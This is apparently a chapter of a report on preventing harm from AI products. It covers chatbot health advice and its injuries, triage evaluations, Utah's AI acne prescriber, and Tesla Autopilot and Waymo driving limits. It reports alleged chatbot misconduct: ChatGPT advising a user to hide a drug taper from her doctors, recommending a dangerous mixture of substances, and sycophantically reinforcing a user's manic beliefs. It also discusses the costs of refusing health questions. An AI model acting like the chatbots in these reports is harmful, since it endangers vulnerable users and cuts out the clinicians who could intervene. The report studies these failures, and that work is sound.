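A checklist for one kind of product can be more specific than a general one. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) is based on 43 studies published up to 2023. Under its guidelines, developers should explain how the chatbot works and what happens to users' data, state its limits and accuracy, and direct users to professional help if they show signs of suicide or self-harm. Other guidelines cover ease of use, empathy, cultural diversity and trust.

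The researchers tried the checklist on Woebot, a widely used mental health chatbot with structured conversations. Some items were easy to judge. Woebot's website stated that the chatbot was unsuitable for crises, and the company published no accuracy figures for its responses. Transparency was harder to judge. Woebot scored well because it disclosed a lot, but it put important information where users were unlikely to find it. Empathy was also hard to judge, because two reviewers could disagree about whether the same reply was kind or merely polite.

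A team could make some checklist items easier to score by turning them into tasks. It could test transparency by asking 20 new users to find out who can read their conversations and counting how many succeed within two minutes, but there is no equally simple test for empathy.

The trial does not show that the checklist predicts harm. The researchers used Woebot to both refine and demonstrate the checklist, and their published observations rely largely on the company's descriptions of its product. They say they did not evaluate whether such chatbots improve well-being.

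Some of the guidelines also conflict. The checklist warns about excessive attachment, yet it recommends humour, personalised conversation and, where appropriate, a human-like tone to build trust. A developer who follows the advice on trust could increase the attachment that the advice on boundaries is supposed to prevent, and checking each item separately would not reveal the conflict.

### Can a team list a harm it has never imagined?

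One objection to all of these methods is that they depend on someone thinking of the harm first. A blank box labelled "possible harms" does not help a team that cannot think of any. The usual reply is that the team can learn about possible harms from past incidents and affected people.

The evidence partly supports that reply. One engineer in the sticky stories study knew enough to recognise a problem and needed only a prompt. The engineer, who worked on software that generates code, dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to the field, spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. After reading the stories, the engineer called them implausible but accepted that such a tool could work worse for code written by people who don't use English.

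Past incidents are less helpful for products with no close predecessors. Autonomous AI agents, for example, made up 1% of the products that Tang and colleagues collected up to October 2024 and 18% of those they added over the next 20 months, so an archive can contain few lessons about them. RiskLens still beat the simpler system on 128 of 150 newer products, but that shows only that it found the more relevant of two old incidents, and neither may have involved the new product's main danger. Archives also include only harms that someone noticed and reported, so they are more likely to record sudden public failures than dependence that develops in private.

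These studies consulted affected people less than the reply suggests. The overlooked people in sticky stories are a language model's guesses. The RiskLens participants were students and researchers, but they pointed out that the system ignored vulnerable groups, local laws and existing safeguards, which led to 13 new features. ECHO goes further by including people without technical expertise, but they respond to scenes based on biases that researchers have already described. This is a good way to find unexpected consequences of a known fault, but it is less likely to reveal an unknown one.

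The objection is therefore right about truly new harms, but many are not new, and companies sometimes foresee a harm and still fail to prevent it. Pak'nSave foresaw that people might misuse its recipe bot, but its safeguard failed. Even a perfect list of hazards would not have prevented that without a test of the safeguard.

### Whether fewer people get hurt

These AI studies measured time, the number and variety of harms listed, the relevance of incidents, or people's opinions of their own plans, but none measured injuries. Those measures are reasonable first steps, but the Ontario study shows that a process can easily appear successful without improving patients' outcomes.

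The gap extends well beyond these tools. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 38 methods for assessing the impact of AI by 2021. It also notes that developers of impact assessment templates rarely publish evaluations of them. In the paper's own evaluation, 13 practitioners and compliance experts gave their views on a finished report about a meeting assistant. They found it more complete than a conventional report, though this does not necessarily make the product safer.

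In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) likewise write that most approaches to evaluating AI lack evidence that they are usable and effective. They tried their own framework for outside assessors on two real systems and found early signs that it identifies problems. They do not claim to have shown that a better process leads to better outcomes, and they say that doing so would take long-term research across many fields.

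One obstacle to testing whether checklists work is that serious harm is rare. The surgical researchers could detect a change with a few thousand patients because 11% had complications before the checklist was introduced. Suppose an AI product injures two people per million sessions and a checklist halves that rate. A study would need roughly 25 million sessions with products that used the checklist and another 25 million with products that didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if some products were more dangerous than others, as they surely would be. Companies would also have to share their injury records, and many have no reliable way of learning that a user was harmed.

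Researchers could run a cheaper test now. They could take products that later hurt people, give teams only the information available before launch, and randomly assign some teams to use a checklist. They could then count how many of the actual harms each team predicted and how many false alarms it raised. RiskLens already has dated incidents and product descriptions they could use. The test would show whether the checklist helped teams predict harms, but not whether anyone would act on the predictions.

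## Health advice from chatbots and physical injury

A product team can easily predict that people will ask a general chatbot about their health. It is harder to predict how an answer could injure someone, because the injury happens only after a person acts on the answer, perhaps weeks later and at home, where the company can't see it. One well-documented case began with a question about salt.

### The man who replaced his salt

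A 60-year-old man came to a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was medically stable at first but soon developed hallucinations and paranoia, according to Dolan's *His psychosis was a mystery* (2025). He had bromism, a now rare condition caused by taking in too much bromide over a long period. Bromide used to be a sedative, and BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that doctors once linked bromism to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions.

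The man had been worried that table salt (sodium chloride) might harm him, and had asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then bought sodium bromide online and ate it instead of salt for three months, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. His doctors described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*.

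The doctors could establish what had poisoned the man, but they never saw his conversation with ChatGPT and so could not establish what its answers had contained. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT themselves, the answer also included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but does not prove it, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question and earlier messages affect later answers. He may have received a warning and ignored it.

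Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the same answer could be correct for one person and lead another to poison himself. An expert who checked it only for factual errors might have approved it. The hazard was that a reader could take an answer about chemistry as advice about food. The exposure occurred when a man planning his meals read the answer, and nobody checked it before he followed it. If the chatbot had asked what he wanted the substitute for, it might have stopped the pathway to injury at the start.

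When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson cited the company's terms, under which its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. But the man was changing his diet, and he probably didn't think of that as treating a condition.

### Two lawsuits over doses and mixtures

On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy who had died that February, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They say she went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none. They also allege that the chatbot advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free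 Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*).

These are allegations. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death. Epilepsy can also kill people who take their medicine as prescribed, so the timing alone does not show that the taper contributed.

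If the parents are right, there were more chances to prevent harm than in the bromide case, because a taper has many steps and the product could have stopped helping at any of them. The alleged advice about secrecy would be the worst part, because a doctor who knew the dose was falling would have been the person most likely to intervene.

Another family sued OpenAI in May 2026 over a college student's overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of substances on the day of the overdose. Advice on doses and mixtures is especially dangerous because a user can follow it exactly, without having to interpret it.

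### Good answers and poor decisions

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised study, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, of how often chatbots mislead people and whether those people would have done better without one. Individual cases can't answer these questions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a GP or call an ambulance.

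The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly Google. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no human involved. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the publisher's press release, gives these results:

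| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* summarizes a study in which people given a chatbot chose the right action no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the condition.

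The two columns show different problems. The models were already poor at choosing an action, so testing their outputs alone would have revealed much of that weakness. The same test would have been badly misleading about identifying conditions, because the models alone were correct in about 60 more cases out of every 100 than the people using them.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out where they went wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes produced misleading answers. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that small changes in a question could produce very different answers, and that users struggled to separate good suggestions from bad ones in the same reply. All of these problems are part of the pathway to harm, so a team that tests only the model's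 answers to complete, well-written questions has tested only one part of it.

Medical training doesn't necessarily close the gap between how well a language model performs alone and how well people perform with its help. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, also summarised in *Exploring patient trust*, access to a model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, though the model did well by itself.

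The Oxford study has two important limits. First, its participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for AI research and evaluation at Stanford University, told The Star that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026). A person in pain can report details that a script leaves out, but may be too frightened to read carefully. Second, the models all date from 2024. Current ones are much more capable and may be better at getting users to mention what they have left out. Higher scores on medical exams would not show this, because the old models already did well when tested without people. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with the new models.

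### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Choosing a course of action mostly means judging urgency, which clinicians call **triage**. A chatbot can err by telling someone with an emergency to wait, or by sending someone with a minor complaint to hospital. In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported, also in *Nature Medicine*, that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

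In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced that figure to only four written cases, two of severe asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues had put each case to the product in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender, and 33 of the 64 answers were not urgent enough. The product had to reply with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and was not allowed to ask questions.

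Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, where most of them work. They gave the basic version of each case to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. They also used the other 56 cases in the original set, most of them less urgent.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low | Correct on all 60 cases |
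|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | One letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| A patient's own style | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| A patient's own style | One letter | 21% | 84.4% |

On the same four basic cases, ChatGPT Health had made one mistake (25%). The headline figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the product would miss an emergency in ordinary use. In a separate experiment with a new asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

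These results don't show that the products are safe. The middle row of the table is the closest to what a real user does, and it has the worst result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that all of those low ratings were advice to see a doctor the same day, and that 60% of the free-text answers told the patient to go to hospital if some further check turned out badly. This is a fair point about the test, since a single message can't show what happens after the check. But the advice works only if a person who is short of breath carries out the check and understands the result, and the Oxford participants often did not know which facts mattered.

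The false alarms are easier to see in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which used 28 cases at each of four levels of urgency. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 emergencies, but their overall accuracy was only 42% to 46%. On the least urgent cases, where any wrong rating has to be too high, GPT-5 overrated 15 of the 28, GPT-5.4 overrated 17 and GPT-4o overrated 19, a false alarm rate of 54% to 68%. These chatbots could still miss emergencies, because a perfect score on 28 cases is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to 12%.

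These results come from different illnesses and different tests, so together they don't measure any one product's performance. They do show why a company should publish both error rates together. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would send many people there unnecessarily.

### Limits a health chatbot could have, and their costs

**Asking for missing facts** is the limit that best fits the bromide case. Microsoft designed Copilot Health to do this, and *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates experimental triage tools that also ask follow-up questions. In one, the patient enters a main complaint and answers yes-or-no questions. A statistical model predicts the urgency, while a language model words the questions and the advice. This division is sensible because a team can test the statistical part separately and the patient doesn't have to guess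 what is relevant. However, the simulations used a language model to play the patient, and the Oxford team found that simulated conversations did not predict the trouble real people had.

Answering questions also takes time. Someone with crushing chest pain should not have to answer ten before learning to call an ambulance, so the questions about immediate danger have to come first. Some users will give up halfway, possibly in the false belief that the chatbot would have told them if anything were wrong.

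**An emergency screen** interrupts the conversation and tells the user to get help now. Its cost depends on how rare emergencies are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 health conversations involve an emergency, and that the screen appears in 95% of those and in 10% of the others:

real alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.10 × 9,900 = 990

Only 95 of the 1,085 alarms, or about 9%, would be real. Some users who got a false alarm would pay for an unnecessary hospital visit, and others would learn to dismiss the screen. Making the alarm less sensitive would reduce both problems but miss more emergencies. A team can ease the trade-off with an intermediate screen that asks one or two questions, but it still has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each emergency it catches.

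**Refusing to give doses** would have blocked the kind of schedule that Wan's parents describe, and the rule is simple to state and fairly simple to test. But it can also injure people. Someone who runs out of an anti-seizure drug and can't get an appointment still has to decide what to do that night, and stopping the drug suddenly can cause seizures. A bare refusal leaves that person to guess or to ask a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

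People who have no doctor to ask have the most to lose when a chatbot refuses to answer a health question. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told KSL that the state has a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). A company can count the questions its chatbot refuses, but it rarely finds out what the users did next, so this harm hardly appears in its records. Injuries from bad answers are easier to detect because some lead to hospital visits or court cases.

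The Oxford trial is some evidence that the loss can be small. The control group, which was given no chatbot, chose the right action as often as the groups that had one, so participants would have lost little on average without those particular chatbots. But the control group could use search engines, and the illnesses were imaginary. The result is weak evidence about someone who needs a prescription, or about newer models that may be more useful than a search.

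A partial refusal is probably better than a complete one. The chatbot could decline to write the tapering schedule but still explain that stopping suddenly is dangerous, list the symptoms that require an ambulance, and suggest a pharmacist or an out-of-hours phone line. This gives up some safety, because a determined user can extract more if the conversation continues, but it gives a person without a doctor something to act on.

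**Handing over to a clinician** addresses that person's problem most directly, if a clinician is available. Telling someone to "see your doctor" is not a handover if they don't have one. A real handover requires paid staff on duty. The tools in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* reduce the effort by writing a summary for the clinician, so the patient doesn't have to start again. However, a clinician in a hurry may trust a summary that omits something.

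### A prescriber that treats only acne

Utah has approved a product that applies most of these limits by doing far less than a general chatbot. Nolla Health began a pilot there on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla's clinicians handle anything else.

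The patient must be an adult in Utah. After an identity check, a consent form and a questionnaire, the app scans the patient's face from five angles and produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Patients pay from $4.99 a month, check in weekly and can message a physician at any time without paying more. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out how the physicians' role shrinks:

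| Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs the state's written approval and must meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Microsoft's published checklists don't set such limits in advance.

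These checks are weaker than they look. If 100 patients pass without a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. The agreement target would allow five disagreements in the first 100 cases, and a disagreement over the strength of a cream matters much less than one over a mole that a doctor should examine. Physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may also be inclined to accept it, which would raise the agreement rate without making patients safer. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That testing helps, but patients using the live system may supply poor photographs or leave out information.

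Choosing acne as the condition to treat provides most of the protection. A wrong cream will usually do less damage than a wrong dose of an anti-seizure drug, and weekly check-ins give Nolla a chance to notice a mistake. The man in Seattle ate bromide for three months without such checks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company also bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's outputs.

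The drawback of this design is that it helps only adults with mild to moderate acne. Widening it would mean taking on more dangerous conditions, and Utah has already had a dispute over that. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026 about an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Boyd said that board members took part in developing the Nolla pilot.

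Fadul hopes to offer the acne service to patients as young as 13, and Nolla is exploring a birth control service. Teenagers may answer the questionnaire differently from adults, and hormonal contraceptives can cause blood clots, so a good record with adult acne would be little evidence that either service would be safe. Under the agreement, Nolla can't add a service to the pilot until the state approves it in writing.

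## Driving systems at Tesla and Waymo

Nolla and Utah reduce the risk from an AI prescriber mainly by restricting what it may treat. Companies can likewise restrict driving systems, which can kill someone within seconds. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Autopilot and asks the driver to supervise it. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat and restricts where they may go.

### Why drivers stop watching

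Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down to keep its distance from the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes the system as Level 2, meaning the car can steer, brake and accelerate but the driver must supervise it constantly. In a December 2023 report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Tesla said drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, pay attention to the road and intervene when needed.

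This is difficult because the driver usually has so little to do. Someone who glances at a phone on a quiet highway will nearly always look up to find the car still in its lane, and may conclude that looking away is safe. A more reliable system teaches that lesson more often, so an improvement can make the car more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early version needs the driver's help once every 1,000 miles, and that drivers fail to respond one time in 100. A later version needs help only once every 5,000 miles, but drivers have relaxed and fail to respond one time in ten. Over a million miles:

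early version: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 crashes

later version: 200 × 0.1 = 20 crashes

Drivers have to intervene a fifth as often with the later version as with the early one, but the later version crashes twice as often. If drivers stopped watching altogether, the system would have to go 100,000 miles between problems to match the early version's crash rate.

To keep drivers attentive, Tesla's cars check for hands on the steering wheel, and some models also monitor the driver with a cabin camera. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives visual and audible alerts. If the driver ignores them, Autopilot can switch itself off, and repeated lapses can lock the driver out of Autopilot.

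The steering-wheel check is a poor measure of attention because a driver can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 crashes in which drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the cars gave no alert until the last minute before the collision, and four gave none at all.

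Autopilot's steering also made it harder for drivers to stay involved. In other companies' systems that NHTSA tested, lane-keeping resumed after a driver adjusted the steering. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The cruise control stayed on, so a driver who didn't notice the change could be travelling at highway speed with nobody steering.

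### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three types. The last column of the table shows the first crashes NHTSA identified in cars with the recall software.

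| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the recall software |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 9 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer, apparently without realising | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal. These were all frontal and killed 14 people. The true number may be higher, because investigators set aside four other fatal crashes they could not assess.

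NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which the driver would have had at least ten. A car at 62 mph covers nearly 140 metres in five seconds, and an alert driver on a dry road can usually stop in about 100 metres. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks at the time.

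This is strong evidence that the checks could pass a driver who was not watching the road. It does not show how common such drivers are, because crash records leave out drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash. It also does not show whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

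NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. The agency called Tesla an outlier among carmakers for having such weak checks on the driver in a system that did so much.

### The recall and the inquiry into it

Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a recall in December 2023. It covered about 2.03 million cars, which received new software over the air. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

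| Problem | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that Autosteer is off | A setting that makes the steering and cruise control switch off together | Off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers can reverse it |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Drivers can still use it there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring just after it starts | Tesla later changed how sensitive this was |
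| Attention drifts during the drive | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | It takes effect only after repeated lapses |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models | It does not make the alert come any sooner |

The suspension is the strongest of these measures because drivers who keep looking away lose something they value. The rest are mostly more frequent or more visible reminders to stay attentive.

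NHTSA closed the crash investigation in April 2024 and, on the same day, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software. In tests with the cabin camera obscured, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

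The monthly crash count was lower after the update, but the comparison is unreliable because cars received the software at different times and the later count was preliminary. NHTSA's supplementary analysis found 216 crashes of the three types between August 2022 and August 2023, or about 17 a month. The 20 later crashes happened over roughly four and a half months, or four to five a month. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a fair comparison. It does not appear to have announced a conclusion by late 2026.

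### The dispute over the name

NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers generally use words such as "assist" or "team".

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) challenged the name "Autopilot" as part of a case against Tesla over misleading marketing. Tesla's website had described a system that could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which its cars could not do. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that using "Autopilot" for driver assistance was misleading and broke state law. In the judge's view, Tesla had followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026).

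The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to act on the name, and Tesla avoided suspension by dropping it from its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

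Tesla has nevertheless sued to overturn the finding, alleging that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). The suit appears to be unresolved. In a separate case, an appeals court in October 2026 threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

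The name "Autopilot" came up in a Miami jury trial over a fatal crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the word "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*).

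Tesla blamed the driver's negligence and denied that the design was defective, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. More broadly, Tesla maintains that the driver is the operator and that the car's alerts remind drivers of their responsibility. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

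Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending and says the law should not require carmakers to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

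That argument is about how much Tesla should pay. A design team has to ask what could have prevented the crash, because the maker may have been able to prevent it even if the driver was mostly to blame. A warning to McGee could protect the couple beside the SUV only if he heeded it. But Tesla is right that no monitoring system can prevent every reckless act. In a later fatal crash in Texas, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

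Restricting where drivers could use Autosteer might have helped in Key Largo. Tesla says it designed basic Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of crossings, but it let drivers switch the system on elsewhere. In July 2023 a Model Y in Virginia hit a lorry that was turning across a rural highway, which also had cross traffic. If Tesla had limited Autosteer to the roads it was designed for, neither driver could have been relying on Autopilot at the crossing. The product would have been less useful, though, and some drivers might have been worse off without its help on ordinary roads.

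### Where a Waymo may drive

A driving system's **operational design domain** is the set of roads and conditions it can handle. The domain can limit the system to an area, a type of road, a maximum speed or certain weather. A Waymo has to stay within its domain because its passengers are not expected to take over.

Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas. It expands by running trials on closed courses, then phased tests on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Permission to operate in a city does not necessarily include its freeways, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists only five areas with freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

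The freeway limit proved too loose. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In another incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective action and restrictions.

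Waymo said that the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but it also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Safety problems had now halted its freeway service in California twice in 2026 (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

These incidents show the main weakness of a limit based on place. A freeway in the permitted area can be full of road workers a few hours later. The car has to recognise the change itself, and if it fails, the passenger may have no way to correct it. The DMV responded with a cruder limit that is easier to enforce, because anyone can see whether a Waymo is on a freeway. That limit doesn't cover construction on city streets, where the service continued.

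In comparisons that Waymo has published, its cars were involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

This is much better evidence than a raw crash count because it accounts for distance driven. But the analysis is Waymo's own, and the result depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. An average over millions of miles is also little help in judging how the cars handle a rare situation such as a freeway closure, and a car that enters a closed freeway without hitting anybody adds nothing to the injury count. Deaths are harder to compare than injuries. American drivers average slightly more than one fatality per 100 million miles, so a fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before its record on deaths means much.

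Waymo has also issued software recalls. A recall can correct a fault across a whole fleet, but every affected car keeps the fault until it gets the fix. In the meantime, Waymo can keep its cars away from the conditions that trigger the fault, if it knows what they are. A company that has sold its cars has to send new limits to them and persuade the owners to accept any that are optional.

Because of the freeway ban, some passengers will travel by human-driven car instead, and if Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways, a few more of them will get hurt. That added risk might still be worth accepting to protect road workers, who did not choose to share the road with a driverless car.

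### When a maker can count on a user's attention

Autopilot relies on drivers to keep monitoring it even though they seldom have to intervene, and to react within seconds when they do. Waymo's system requires almost nothing of its passengers, but it relies on other people on the road to behave in ways the car can interpret, including a police officer who is deliberately blocking traffic.

Tesla is now also trying Waymo's approach. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla cannot blame a passenger for failing to steer. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards.

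A maker can reasonably rely on a driver's attention when the task itself requires it. A driver whose car only brakes in an emergency still has to steer, and will notice within moments if their attention slips. Once the car also steers, the maker needs to measure attention directly, because a hand on the wheel is not enough evidence that the driver is watching the road. The car needs to warn a distracted driver early enough for them to recover. If they don't respond, the car needs to respond safely itself, since suspending their access to the system later does not prevent an immediate crash.

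The maker should also measure how often supervisors catch a failure. In a simulator or on a closed course, it can wait until an uneventful drive has lasted long enough for people to relax, then stage a failure and count how many drivers respond in time. Products that rely on a person to approve an AI's decisions need the same kind of test. Nolla's physicians, for instance, may see hundreds of sound acne prescriptions before a dangerous one. The company could check whether they are still reading carefully by including a few it knows are wrong.

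## ChatGPT and users in mental distress

A staged failure can show whether a driver or a physician is paying attention at one moment, but chatbots can harm people over weeks of replies that each look harmless or even kind. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus for ChatGPT, although many people had started using it for that.

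### How conversations can make people worse

A chatbot can harm a user in distress by strengthening a false belief. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. If the chatbot treats this as play and asks interested questions, it can strengthen the belief, and the user could then get into a car. In a similar case, a man with bipolar disorder alleged in a 2026 lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

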